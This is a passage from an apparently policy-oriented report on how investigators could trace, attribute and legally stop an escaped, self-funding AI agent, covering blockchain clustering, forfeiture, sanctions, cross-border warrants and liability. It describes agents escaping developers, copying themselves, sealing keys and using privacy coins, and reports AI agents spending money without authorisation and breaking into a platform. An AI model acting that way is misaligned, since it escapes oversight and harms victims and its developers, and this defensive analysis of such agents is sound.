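Smith and colleagues told the players halfway through who was responsible, so the exercise shows how much depends on attribution but not whether anyone could identify the culprit in a week. The attack was also vastly larger than anything a single self-funding agent is likely to cause. Participants did find some measures they would take whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised, and this result is more useful for a smaller case.

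Investigators pursuing a self-funding agent can also ask companies to preserve records, copy a server's contents and map the agent's suppliers before they know whether a person is in control. But they can't decide how long to wait until they know. If there is a human operator, it may be worth taking weeks to arrange to catch him with his laptop open, but if nobody is in control, the delay gives the agent time to earn money and perhaps copy itself.

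### Who launched the agent

The easiest case is an agent whose deployer is known. Many people build agents openly, so their names may be on the first hosting bill or in a public post about the project. If such an agent gets out of control, its deployer may be as keen to stop it as the police are. Investigators can ask the deployer for the original instructions, the list of accounts and any copies of the private keys. A deployer who fears blame may be less forthcoming, so it is important to know early what the deployer is legally responsible for.

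Investigators have to find an anonymous deployer in much the same way they found Ulbricht and Cazes. Somebody put the first money in the wallet, opened the first accounts and obtained the model. That person may also have tested an early version or asked for help with the code. A search for the earliest appearance of the agent's name, wallet address or distinctive code could turn up a post like altoid's. Investigators lose some of these leads if the agent uses an open-weight model or a host that doesn't check its customers' identities. They also have to separate the deployer's early posts from everything the agent has published since, a problem Alford didn't have.

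Once an AI developer recognises an escaped agent as its own, there is little doubt about where it came from. The developer may have logs of the agent's training, its tests and the commands it ran before escaping, and could learn from them what the agent can do and which passwords it took. These logs would be far more detailed than anything police had on Silk Road before the arrest. But somebody has to read them, and OpenAI took three months to notice its model's unauthorised spending. The logs may also stop at the moment of escape. The developer can keep watching the agent's requests if the agent still uses the developer's hosted model, but not if it uses a copy running on somebody else's machines.

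### When an arrest helps

Arresting a deployer can stop an agent only if the deployer still has some control over it. Even having the agent's files may not be enough. Hu and Fangting describe agents, such as Spore.fun's token-selling agents, that create their private keys inside a "trusted execution environment", a protected part of a computer chip. The design is meant to prevent anyone, including the deployer, from extracting the keys.

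| The deployer's position | What an arrest can do |
|---|---|
| Holds the wallet keys or server passwords | Lets police take the money or shut down the server, if they get the keys or passwords |
| Keeps launching new copies | Stops those launches but leaves existing copies running |
| Has lost the keys, or never had access to them | May produce information about how the agent works, but no control over it |
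| Has died | Nothing, though a search of the person's devices may still find keys |

If the deployer holds the keys, how the police make the arrest matters as much as it did with Ulbricht. If the laptop were locked and the suspect refused to talk, they would have very little. The agent may also have the keys, in which case it can still move the money after the deployer is arrested.

Whether it helps to arrest a deployer who keeps launching copies depends on how many copies the agent starts itself. Suppose defenders shut down three copies a day, while the deployer launches two and the existing copies start two more. The total grows by one a day. Arresting the deployer would make it shrink by one a day. But if the existing copies were starting four a day, the total would still grow by one a day after the arrest.

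Arresting a fraudster who directs an agent could even make matters worse if police don't get the keys, because the agent may carry on with nobody able to switch it off. Cazes's death shows how quickly police can lose the chance to ask for a password. Before an arrest, police should find out whether the agent would keep running without its owner, and plan to secure its servers and keys during the arrest.

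Prison can't deter software, so a sentence can only deter the people who might launch the next agent. The judge who sentenced Ulbricht to life in May 2015 thought the sentence could strongly deter others because the case had received so much publicity. It did not deter Cazes, who had opened AlphaBay after Ulbricht's arrest and kept running it for two years after the sentence. But he is only one case, and nobody can count the people who decided against opening a market. Ulbricht had served 11 years when President Trump pardoned him in January 2025, which may have weakened the deterrent. The threat of prison is unlikely to deter someone who launches an agent as a legal experiment and doesn't expect to lose control of it.

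## Following its payments on the blockchain

Even if nobody knows who launched an agent, its cryptocurrency payments normally stay on a public ledger. Investigators start from one address they know the agent uses. They then look for its other addresses, work out which companies it pays, and ask those companies for their records.

### Grouping addresses

Clustering means grouping addresses that probably belong to one owner. The main method on Bitcoin is the common-input rule, also called the multi-input heuristic or "co-spend". A single bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses, and the sender needs the private key for each one, so one person or organisation probably controls them all.

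Suppose addresses A and B pay together in one transaction, and B and C pay together in another:

1. The first transaction suggests that A and B have the same owner.
2. The second suggests that B and C have the same owner.
3. B is in both, so the rule treats A, B and C as one owner's, although A and C never paid together.

An investigator who knew only about A can now read the payment histories of B and C. Software repeats this across the whole blockchain.

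Investigators can add more addresses to the cluster by looking for change. A bitcoin payment has to spend each sum it draws on in full. If A holds 0.6 bitcoin, B holds 0.5 and their owner pays 1 bitcoin for a server, the remaining 0.1 (ignoring fees) goes back to the owner, often at a new address, D. If investigators recognise D as the change address, they add it to the cluster.

But the ledger doesn't label change. An investigator who mistakes the hosting company's address for the change address will add it to the agent's cluster, and may then treat all the company's money as the agent's. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) warns that some rules merge addresses based on a single transaction, which can combine unrelated users. Researchers don't agree on how to handle change. Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering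 in Bitcoin*, call clustering "more intuitive than rigorous" and note that many studies ignore change and others use just one rule to detect it.

Investigators and courts often trace these methods to *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), by Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues, but the common-input rule is older. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering*, Harrigan and Fretter (2016) point out that Bitcoin's creator had noted it. Meiklejohn and colleagues combined it with a rule for identifying change and with purchases from real businesses, which let them put names to clusters.

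An agent paid in stablecoins would often use Ethereum or a similar blockchain. The common-input rule is much less useful on Ethereum, where an account keeps its balance at one address and an ordinary payment comes from that address alone. Researchers have since adapted clustering to Ethereum, according to *AMLBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate money laundering. Investigators can list the agent's payments if it keeps one address for months, but tracing them across many addresses would be harder than on Bitcoin.

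### Putting a name to a cluster

An investigator can label a cluster by buying something from a darknet market, noting the address that receives the money, and giving that address's cluster the market's name. Chainalysis used such transactions, among other methods, to identify the markets that ElBahrawy and colleagues studied. It left addresses "unnamed" if they didn't meet all the conditions, so the data missed some of the markets' addresses.

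An investigator could do the same with an agent by hiring it for a small job and seeing where it asks for payment.

Labels can also come from leaked data, court documents and companies that share their addresses. *Linking Cryptoasset Attribution Tags to Knowledge Graph Entities* (2025) warns that a wrong label can mislead an investigation or lead to a false accusation. *SoK* (2025), a review of technology for anti-money-laundering checks, points out that labels also need constant upkeep by hand.

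*Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023) calls a link to an exchange arguably the most important information in practice, because police can ask the exchange for its customer's details. In the United States, they can do this with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over records. If the exchange checked the customer's identity, its reply may include a name and a bank account, neither of which is on the blockchain.

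### Silk Road's missing money

Investigators can trace payments years after they were made. In November 2020 the US government seized about 69,370 bitcoin, then worth roughly $1 billion, from a hacker whom prosecutors called Individual X. According to the forfeiture complaint, investigators and a blockchain-analysis company had found large transfers out of Silk Road in 2012 that the market's database did not record as withdrawals by vendors or staff. They followed the coins to an address where most of them had sat since 2013. Individual X agreed to give up the coins. The complaint does not name this person or explain how investigators linked the address to them.

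James Zhong took about 50,000 bitcoin from Silk Road in September 2012 by exploiting a flaw in its withdrawal system. In November 2021 agents searched his house in Georgia and seized more than 50,000 bitcoin, some of it on a small computer hidden in a popcorn tin. CNBC later reported that Zhong had given himself away by sending a small amount connected with the theft to an exchange that knew who he was.

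Tracing also helped expose Shaun Bridges and Carl Force, two federal agents who stole bitcoin while investigating Silk Road. A US tax investigator compared blockchain payments with records from exchanges and banks. Force had cashed out through exchange accounts in his own name. Bridges had sent stolen bitcoin to the exchange Mt. Gox, which wired the proceeds to a company he controlled.

In these cases, investigators could use Silk Road's seized records to identify which addresses belonged to the market and which withdrawals were legitimate. Someone tracing an agent may have only one address to start from and no such records to compare it with. Zhong's theft remained traceable for nine years, though, so investigators who lose an agent's trail should keep checking its old addresses.

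### How often clustering is right

Researchers can test clustering only if they know who owned the addresses. An early test used a flaw in some bitcoin wallet programs that leaked which addresses belonged together. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) reports that the common-input rule linked 69.34 percent of a wallet's addresses on average, which was encouraging for such a simple rule but still missed almost a third.

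Police seizures have since allowed a more realistic test. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared Chainalysis's labels with the seized records of the service BestMixer and two darknet markets, Hansa and Wall Street Market. Fewer than 0.5 percent of the results were false positives, so Chainalysis rarely credited a service with something that wasn't its own. But its accuracy ranged from 24.54 to 94.85 percent, so investigators couldn't assume that it had found everything. Lubbertsen and colleagues describe the results as a reliable lower bound.

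A critic whose article the exchange MEXC republished argues that even this test was too easy, because Chainalysis had access to data on these three services when it built its methods. The objection is reasonable and particularly relevant to an agent that nobody has investigated before, since a new target might be harder to trace.

The common-input rule did much worse by itself in the most recent test. *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026) checked the rule against lists of addresses that European cryptocurrency companies had to report by law. The paper measured precision (how much of what the rule grouped together belonged together) and recall (how much of what belonged together the rule found).

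| What Müller and colleagues measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Reported addresses only | No mergers between companies; recall 0.71 |
| Full clusters, including addresses that no company had reported | Precision 0.36; recall 0.44 |

The better result depended mostly on one large company, and for some companies the rule failed almost completely. If a company's list was incomplete, some of the addresses counted as errors may in fact have belonged to it. Even so, Müller and colleagues conclude that prosecutors and judges need to consider these weaknesses before relying on a cluster to justify suspicion or a seizure.

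In *Ghost Clusters*, Lubbertsen and colleagues used illegal services to test a commercial product that combines several methods, whereas Müller and colleagues tested one rule on legitimate companies. The low false positive rate in *Ghost Clusters* therefore doesn't apply to an investigator who uses the common-input rule alone.

Missed addresses also make an agent look poorer than it is. Suppose investigators find $14,400 in its cluster and know that it spends $480 a day. With no new income, it appears to have enough money for 30 days. But if they have found only a quarter of its money, it has $57,600 and can keep going for 120 days. They shouldn't count on it going broke soon unless they have some other reason to think they have found most of its wallets.

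### The Bitcoin Fog dispute

US courts had accepted clustering in search warrant applications before anyone seriously challenged it as expert evidence at trial. *In re Search Multiple Email Accounts Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2703* is one such warrant case. The lawyer Schwinger (2024) explains in *When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test* that a warrant requires only probable cause, a different test from the one for expert testimony.

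The challenge came in the prosecution of Roman Sterlingov, whom the US government accused of running Bitcoin Fog, a mixer that pooled customers' coins and paid out different ones to make payments harder to trace. The government alleged that Bitcoin Fog had handled more than 1.2 million bitcoin, worth about $335 million at the time of the transactions, according to Midpage's case summary, *United States v. Sterlingov* (2021). One expert from the FBI and another from Chainalysis relied on Chainalysis's Reactor software to connect Bitcoin Fog's addresses with one another and with darknet markets.

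Sterlingov's lawyers called Reactor "junk science" with no known error rate or peer review. Their expert, who worked for a rival analysis company owned by Mastercard, wrote a 41-page report calling Chainalysis's results "unverifiable", as Fortune (2024) reported. She also objected that no standards body oversees such companies. But she accepted that the common-input rule was "highly reliable". Her main criticism of the software was that its behavioural clustering, which groups addresses whose transactions share unusual technical features, was "error-prone". In February 2024 Mastercard withdrew her testimony, saying the data she had relied on was "unverifiable and unauditable".

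The government relied on its experts' experience and on a small test. One expert testified that she didn't know of a single false positive. The FBI had sent money through Bitcoin Fog and worked out by hand that five addresses belonged to it. Reactor had identified four of them, and the government attributed the omission of the fifth to the software's conservative method. Another company's software had produced matching results.

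Judge Randolph Moss admitted the evidence. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024), he acknowledged that Chainalysis kept no central record of its error rate but found the software "highly reliable—and, if anything, conservative". He noted that anyone could check a cluster against the public blockchain with a pencil, paper and several hours. He gave little weight to the criticism of behavioural clustering, partly because the defence expert's employer was developing its own version.

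The defence was right that nobody had measured the error rate. Five addresses are far too few to estimate one, and an expert may know of no false positives because their company doesn't count them. The judge's point about checking results by hand is persuasive for the common-input rule but weaker for behavioural clustering, because the government wanted to keep the detailed rules secret. It argued that criminals could use the rules to avoid detection, according to the ruling quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. This is a real danger, but secrecy also makes it harder for a defendant to show that the software is wrong.

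The ruling decided only that the jury could hear the evidence. The jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024, and a judge sentenced him to more than 12 years in prison. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence linking him to Bitcoin Fog reliable enough, as Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports. The appeal hearing was mostly about whether the case belonged in a Washington court, according to the news site index.vn, so the outcome is weak evidence of how often clustering goes wrong.

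Behavioural clustering works well for very large services because their many transactions leave a recognisable pattern. A single small agent may not make enough payments to leave one. Agents built from the same free template might well share a pattern, but some of those agents could be law-abiding ones run by unrelated people. Investigators should look for another kind of evidence, such as a host's records, before treating two agents with the same pattern as copies in the same family.

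### What mixers, swaps and privacy coins take away

Investigators can often see money entering and leaving a mixer, but not which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. They may still know that a target used the mixer. In the Bitcoin Fog case, the government traced about $78 million in direct transactions between the mixer and darknet markets. Some forms of mixing also cause false matches, because the common-input rule treats several people who combine their payments in one transaction as a single owner.

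Mixing doesn't always completely hide the connection between deposits and withdrawals. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash*, studied a mixer that runs as a program on several blockchains. They matched deposits with withdrawals using repeated addresses, links through other transactions, and the order in which the deposits and withdrawals occurred. Matches based on order are only probable, so someone who relies on them to freeze a wallet could easily freeze the wrong one.

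When money is swapped between blockchains, it leaves one ledger and reappears on another as a different coin, so investigators have to connect two transactions that may have no address in common. *SoK* lists these cross-chain gaps among the main limits of clustering. A company that handled the swap may have a record linking the two transactions, but if a program handled it, investigators may have to rely on the amounts and times.

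Monero, a privacy coin, hides the sender, the recipient and the amount, so investigators can't build a cluster from its ledger as they can with Bitcoin. They also can't see an agent's balance, which makes it very difficult to estimate how long its money will last. They can still get Monero from a company that holds it for a customer. The US Department of Justice reported that the assets Sterlingov forfeited included Monero in accounts at the exchange Kraken. The authorities could reach those coins because Kraken controlled them, so the case isn't evidence that anyone can trace Monero held in an agent's own wallet.

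An agent that uses Monero still has to find a host that accepts it or swap it for something else. Investigators who lose the trail on the blockchain can sometimes pick it up again at the company that handled the payment or swap.

### Following an agent's rent

A darknet market's operator eventually wants to spend the profits, which in the cases above often meant using a cryptocurrency exchange. But an agent that pays its suppliers in cryptocurrency may never deal with a company that knows its customers' names.

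But the agent does have to pay rent regularly. Suppose its known address sends about $480 a day to the same recipient. An investigator could rent a machine from a likely hosting company and see whether that payment goes to the same cluster of addresses. Once the investigator has found the right company, its billing records should show which machine each payment covered, even if the company never asked for the customer's name. It needs that information to decide which machines to keep running.

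The closest published example is again Bitcoin Fog. Investigators linked Sterlingov to the mixer partly by analysing the payment for its domain name. They also used information from a Google account and small test payments from his account at Mt. Gox. The domain payment helped identify the operator, but only together with records from companies where he had accounts. There appears to be no well-documented case in which police found a hidden server mainly by tracing the rent payments for it.

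The evidence that investigators would lose a way to get a name is therefore stronger than the evidence that they could find the machine. Accounts at exchanges helped investigators identify Zhong, Force, Bridges and Sterlingov. An agent that avoids exchanges would deny them that step, which mattered most. Finding its machines by tracing its rent payments is plausible, especially if it pays one host from one address, but investigators haven't yet shown that this works. They also need a name less than they did with Silk Road, because a billing record that points to the right server could be enough to stop an agent that runs in only one place.

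Different payments can lead to different records:

| Payment | Who may have a record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| First deposit into the agent's wallet | The exchange that sold the coins | The person who launched the agent |
| Income | Clients or the platform that paid the agent | Its accounts and the work it does |
| Regular rent | The host, or a company that handles payments for it | The machine and how long the agent has paid for it |
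| Payments for a hosted model | The model provider or reseller | The account through which the agent uses the model |
| Money sent to a new wallet | Perhaps nobody | A possible copy, or only a transfer between the agent's own wallets |

The agent's first deposit is especially worth tracing because the agent can't change it later. Somebody may have bought those coins at an exchange before the agent made any decisions. Investigators can follow the coins back even if the agent has avoided exchanges ever since, though the buyer may have sold them before they reached the person who launched the agent.

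If the agent has copied itself, the common-input rule will group the copies only when their addresses fund the same transaction. Copies with separate wallets may look like unrelated customers, so investigators should trace where each wallet's first funds came from. A transfer from an old wallet to a new one, followed by a first payment to another hosting company, would be a good reason to suspect a copy. Investigators would still need that company's records to tell whether the agent had copied itself or only moved to a new host.

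## Legal power to act when the target is software

Investigators who have traced an agent's payments to a company still need legal authority to make that company act. They can usually get it by building a case against a suspect. But they can't charge an agent, because legal systems don't treat AI software as a legal actor, as Qu and colleagues point out. A court can still rule on the money itself, let police search a computer, or order a company to stop serving a customer without a defendant.

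### Taking the coins to court

In rem forfeiture is a court action against property instead of a person. In the United States, the government files a complaint that names the property and explains how it is connected to a crime. It must show that the connection is more likely than not, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. It must also publish a notice and notify anyone who appears to have an interest in the property. Anyone who wants the property must file a claim under penalty of perjury. If nobody does, the government can win by default.

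The US government got some of Silk Road's bitcoin through a civil case that prosecutors in New York brought against the market's assets in 2013. Nobody claimed the 29,655 bitcoin on the market's servers, so in January 2014 a judge awarded them to the government, along with the Silk Road website. A jury didn't convict Ulbricht until about a year later. He did claim the roughly 144,000 bitcoin on his computers, so the government took longer to get those.

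In *United States v. Approximately 69,370 Bitcoin*, the later case over the coins that Individual X had taken, a company called Battle Born Investments said it had bought the rights to the coins from the bankruptcy estate of a man it connected with the theft. The courts found its evidence too weak to support a claim. The dispute ended in October 2024, almost four years after the seizure, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it. The government held the coins throughout, so the delay didn't give anyone a chance to spend them.

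An agent couldn't contest a claim on its wallet, since it isn't a legal person and can't swear to anything. These people might try:

- The deployer could say the money is theirs. But they would have to say so under oath, which would be awkward for someone who also says they lost control of the agent.
- Victims could claim stolen coins if they can trace them. The US Department of Justice can also return forfeited money to victims afterwards.
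- A host with unpaid bills or a client who paid for unfinished work would probably fail, because US law doesn't count someone who is merely owed money as an owner of particular coins.

Proving a crime may be harder than defeating these claims. Forfeiture law doesn't let a government take money just because nobody owns it, so a government might be unable to seize what an agent earns in honest fees. Even theft by an agent raises a problem, because most crimes require a guilty state of mind. Hu and Fangting point out that an agent has no criminal intent in law, and that people it hires without telling them its plans lack the necessary knowledge. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if they could show that a person launched the agent to commit fraud. No court appears to have ruled on whether the proceeds of a "crime" that no human intended can be forfeited. Victims can also sue to recover their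 property without proving that anyone committed a crime.

Hu and Fangting also consider rules for ownerless things. In some legal systems, ownerless property passes to the state, and a wild animal belongs to whoever captures it. These are analogies in a work of speculative design, and existing law doesn't fit an agent well. US unclaimed-property laws, for example, mostly require banks and other companies to hand over to the state accounts that have been inactive for years. If an agent holds its own keys, no company holds its funds, and its wallet is in constant use.

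A forfeiture order also only changes who owns the coins, and the government still needs a way to move them.

### What the Tornado Cash ruling changed

Sanctions let a government act without a trial. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can put a foreign person or organisation on a sanctions list. Americans must then stop dealing with that person or organisation and freeze any of its property they hold. In August 2022 OFAC listed Tornado Cash, the mixer that runs as a program on several blockchains.

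Tornado Cash consists largely of smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that run when somebody sends them a transaction. Its developers could still change some of these contracts but had permanently given up the power to change others. Six users sued, basing their case on the unchangeable contracts, according to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024). They lost in the first court, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024).

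The sanctions law in question lets the government block "property" in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The court reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Property is something that a person can own.
2. An owner can keep other people from using it.
3. Nobody, including the developers, could change or remove these contracts or keep anyone from using them.
4. The contracts were therefore not property, and OFAC had no power to block them.

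OFAC's regulations define property broadly enough to include contracts and services, but the court decided that Tornado Cash's code was neither, as BakerHostetler's *Victory for Tornado Cash as Court Rules Sanctions Were Unlawful* (2024) notes. A legal contract needs at least two parties, and the code had no second party. The court treated the code as a tool for providing a service, not as the service itself.

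The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025. The following month a judge in Texas declared the original listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. A separate appeal in another circuit ended that July without a decision on the same question, so the Fifth Circuit's reasoning binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. That reasoning also didn't protect the software's developers from prosecution. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges.

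Most of what a self-funding agent relies on would probably count as property under the Fifth Circuit's test:

| Part of the agent | Who can keep others from using it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Coins in its wallet | Whoever holds the private key | Property |
| Coins whose key is sealed inside a protected chip | Only the agent can use the key | Probably property, since a person could own such coins |
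| Rented server | The hosting company | The hosting company's property |
| The agent's program on that server | The hosting company, which can delete it | Probably property |
| A program stored as an unchangeable smart contract | Nobody | Not property, like the Tornado Cash contracts |
| Downloaded copies of an open-weight model | Each person who has a copy, but only for that copy | Unclear; the maker may have legal rights but can't recall the files |

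OFAC may have more trouble showing a foreign interest in the agent's wallet than showing that the wallet is property. If nobody owns the agent, OFAC may be unable to name a foreign person with an interest in the wallet. If the only person with an interest is an American living in the United States, this law doesn't cover the wallet. The Fifth Circuit decided the case on the meaning of "property", so the question of foreign interest is still open. OFAC could more easily list a foreign company that serves the agent. It has already listed the exchange Garantex and some hosting companies.

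The ruling also interprets only one sanctions law, so it doesn't stop a court from ordering the forfeiture of an agent's coins under a different law or ordering a host to turn off a server.

### Warrants for a computer in an unknown place

A US judge can usually authorise searches only within their own district, which is a problem if nobody knows where the computer is. Partly for this reason, a federal magistrate judge in Texas refused in 2013 to let the FBI secretly install software on a computer.

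Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let a judge in a district connected with the crime authorise a remote search in two situations. The first is when somebody has used technology to conceal the computer's location, which would normally cover a server behind Tor. The second is a hacking investigation involving damaged computers in at least five districts, which fits a botnet better than an agent that rents its own machines. In both situations, officers must make a reasonable effort to notify the person whose property they searched. For an agent, this would presumably mean notifying the hosting company and any deployer they had identified.

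These warrants can sometimes cover deletion too. In April 2021 a federal court in Houston let the FBI remove "web shells", small programs that give hackers remote access, from hundreds of servers in the United States. The FBI copied each shell as evidence, then sent the shell a command that made the server delete it. It didn't ask the owners first, and it didn't change their other software. This is the closest precedent for deleting an agent from somebody else's machine. But the FBI knew exactly where each shell was and how to send it commands, and it might not know either of those things about an agent.

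A US warrant also gives no authority in other countries. In 2015, the FBI used software to identify visitors to Playpen, a child-abuse site on Tor. It acted under a single warrant from Virginia, but the software reached more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries. If a server's location is hidden, investigators may break another country's law before they know which country the server is in. They should decide beforehand who will contact the foreign authorities once they learn the location, and whether to stop the search until those authorities agree.

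### Asking another country for help

If investigators know a server is abroad, they usually have to ask for mutual legal assistance, in which one country uses its legal powers on behalf of another. The requesting country's justice ministry sends the request to its counterpart, which checks it against local law. The counterpart may ask whether the conduct would also be a crime there, which could be a problem if the agent has only earned money and refused to stop. A local court or prosecutor then issues an order, police carry it out, and someone decides whether the evidence can leave the country.

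President Obama's review group on surveillance reported in 2013 that legal assistance requests to the United States took about ten months on average. The following year, a Council of Europe committee found that responses typically took six to 24 months. These figures are old and mostly concern evidence, but they give a rough idea of the delay. An agent that spends $480 a day would need about $144,000 to last ten months without income. With less, it might run out of money before the reply arrived, but an agent that could cover its costs would have ten months in which to move.

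Securing a server can be much faster than handing over its data. In July 2020, after a preliminary US request, German prosecutors secured a server in Saxony in a case concerning BlueLeaks, a large collection of leaked US police files. In a statement published in MuckRock's *BlueLeaks server seizure (Federal Bureau of Investigation)*, the prosecutors called this a provisional measure. They would consider a formal court seizure once the official US request arrived, and Germany's Federal Office of Justice would decide whether the United States could have the data. Securing the server might be enough to stop an agent, and the evidence could follow months later.

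EU countries can also use a European Investigation Order, which authorities in one member state send directly to those in another. The receiving country normally has 30 days to accept the order and a further 90 to carry it out, but for urgent measures to preserve evidence it should decide within 24 hours if it can. Investigators can avoid much of the delay by preparing early. In an operation against a criminal proxy service with servers in six countries, Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together, had the orders ready before the day of the raids (Eurojust, *Servers used cybercrime around world taken down*). In another operation, against a group that was attacking websites, it also dealt with last-minute requests on the day itself (Eurojust, *Hacktivist group responsible cyberattacks critical infrastructure Europe taken down*). Preparation works best when the servers stay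 where they are, because if an agent moves to a country that isn't part of the plan, somebody has to start a new request.

### The Amsterdam server

A request that goes through quickly may also get too little scrutiny. On 13 October 2026, Amsterdam police acted on a US request and seized a server belonging to Autistici/Inventati (A/I), an Italian collective that had provided email and web hosting to left-wing groups for 25 years. *Amsterdam police seize server belonging to leftist internet service provider A/I* (De Koning, 2026) quotes a police spokesperson as saying of such requests, "You simply carry that out." The police were copying the entire server to send to the United States and would then return it.

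The US government put the Italian hosting collective Autistici/Inventati (A/I) on its terrorism sanctions list in late August, saying it had supported Antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement that the Trump administration considers a terrorist organisation. Within a week A/I lost its .org domain, its payment processor and its bank. It soon announced that it was closing, affecting about 16,000 mailboxes and 10,000 blogs, according to The Next Web's *Italian hosting collective Autistici/Inventati is shutting down after a US terrorist designation*.

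A/I has asked an Amsterdam court to declare the seizure unlawful and have the copy destroyed. It argues that handing over the whole server is disproportionate and could discourage free speech, and that it never had a chance to defend itself against the US sanctions. The hearing is due on 9 December 2026. Waag Futurelab's *Autistici/Inventati dient klaagschrift in bij rechtbank na inbeslagename server* explains that other people who thought their data was on the server could also file complaints.

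The sanctions listing clearly did more damage to A/I's users than the seizure, which came after the services had closed. One person close to the group told De Koning that the server was encrypted and held nothing that could harm them. Monroy (2026), in *Why has the US seized Autistici/Inventati servers in Amsterdam?*, thinks A/I had probably already wiped it. The objection to copying everything is still serious, because the police apparently didn't separate suspects' data from everyone else's.

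In an earlier raid on A/I in Norway, police took entire hard drives that held data on 7,000 uninvolved users, according to PogoWasRight's *Norwegian police raid Autistici scoop up records of 7000 users*. In 2004, Italian authorities investigating posts on Indymedia, an activist news network, asked the United States for help. The subpoena covered only log files connected with particular web pages, according to court papers that EFF, a digital-rights group, later got unsealed. But the hosting company Rackspace handed over whole servers in London.

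Police acting against an agent could do the same kind of harm, because hosting companies often put many customers on one physical machine. An order should therefore identify the agent's account and ask the host to suspend and copy only that account. Seizing the whole machine is easier to justify if the agent is its only customer.

Broad seizures can also make other countries less willing to help next time. The Dutch MP Barbara Kathmann said the A/I case "sets a dangerous precedent" (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Police quietly seize left-wing activist server for US government*). On 6 November the justice minister told parliament that he couldn't yet answer MPs' questions about the seizure because he was still waiting for information (Van Weel, 2026, *Uitstel beantwoording vragen van de leden Teunissen en Dobbe*). On 9 November another MP proposed a motion asking the government to check whether it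 examines foreign requests critically enough and protects other people's data (Beckerman, 2026, *Motie van het lid Beckerman*). If the Netherlands tightens its checks, an urgent request about a rogue agent could also take longer.

### Civil orders against unknown defendants

Companies can go to court themselves, and Microsoft has often done so against botnets. In February 2010 it sued the unknown operators of the Waledac botnet as "John Does". A federal court in Virginia ordered VeriSign, which runs the .com registry, to disable 277 domain names. Microsoft got the order without warning the operators, who might otherwise have moved the botnet elsewhere. In March 2011 it used a similar case against the Rustock botnet to seize servers from five hosting companies in seven US cities.

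In US federal courts, an emergency order of this kind lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. The company then has to try to notify the defendants and ask for a longer order. If nobody turns up, the company can win by default without ever learning who the defendants were.

Hu and Fangting imagine a family with a court order against a dead man's agent and "no address to serve them to". Courts have allowed service without an address. In 2022 a New York court let the exchange LCX serve an unknown thief by sending a token with a link to the documents to the wallet that held the stolen money. The same method would work for an agent's wallet, but the plaintiff would still have to name a defendant. "John Doe" stands for a person whose name is unknown, and a judge might ask whether there is such a person. The plaintiff could instead name whoever launched the agent.

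The plaintiff also needs an injury of its own. A company that the agent hacked or defrauded would have one, as might a model provider whose service the agent used without permission. If the agent has only done honest work and paid its bills, there may be nobody who can sue.

Civil orders can hurt bystanders as badly as police seizures do. In 2014 Microsoft used a civil order to take control of domains belonging to No-IP, a company that provides web addresses, because criminals were using some of them. Microsoft couldn't filter the traffic properly, and many of No-IP's ordinary customers lost their service. The judge usually hears only one side at first, so the company asking for the order should explain who else the order might affect.

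### Who could be liable

Somebody may have to pay for the damage even if nobody controls the agent any longer, most obviously the person who deployed it. A person who launches an agent to steal is responsible for the theft, much as if they had used any other tool. A deployer who meant no harm could still be negligent, for instance by giving an agent money and passwords without any way to turn it off. Qu and colleagues point out that harm becomes harder to trace to one person's decision over time, because an agent that has rewritten its strategies and started successors may behave very differently from the original.

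Developers face growing legal risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). No court has ruled on this yet. The case is simpler than most rogue-agent cases would be, since OpenAI both made the agents and ran them. A ruling against OpenAI wouldn't necessarily make a developer liable when a stranger downloads its open-weight model and builds an agent with it.

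Hosting companies are usually not liable for what customers do without their knowledge. In the EU, a host that learns of illegal content has to act quickly or it can lose this protection. A clear written warning about an agent could be useful even before a court order, because the host can't later say it didn't know. Sanctions law can be stricter. Willkie's *Dutch authorities arrest two men suspected of violating Russia sanctions* (2026) describes a case about a web hosting company in which Dutch investigators arrested two men in May 2026 on suspicion of providing resources to organisations under EU sanctions.

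The law could also make the agent itself answerable. Qu and colleagues consider a limited form of legal personality, similar to a company's, under which an agent could be sued or fined and required to carry insurance or post a bond. This would give courts a defendant, but Qu and colleagues warn that full legal personhood could become a "liability shield" for people who deliberately leave an agent to take the blame for harm.

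They prefer to attach duties to the agent's assets, including a way to freeze or seize its money, while keeping liability for people who substantially help to deploy the agent or benefit from it, especially if they left out required safeguards. This would avoid the shield, but the wallet may hold too little to cover the losses. If an agent with $14,400 causes $1 million in losses, its wallet could repay less than 1.5 percent. A bond would help only if somebody posted it before the agent escaped, and a deployer who wants to stay anonymous wouldn't volunteer to post one. Deployers and other beneficiaries would therefore have to cover most of the loss.

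Even liability depends on finding the people responsible. Qu and colleagues doubt that the threat of it would deter people who launch agents anonymously or out of ideology. It would probably have more effect on developers, hosts and other companies that have assets to lose and can't easily disappear.

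## Freezing and seizing its money

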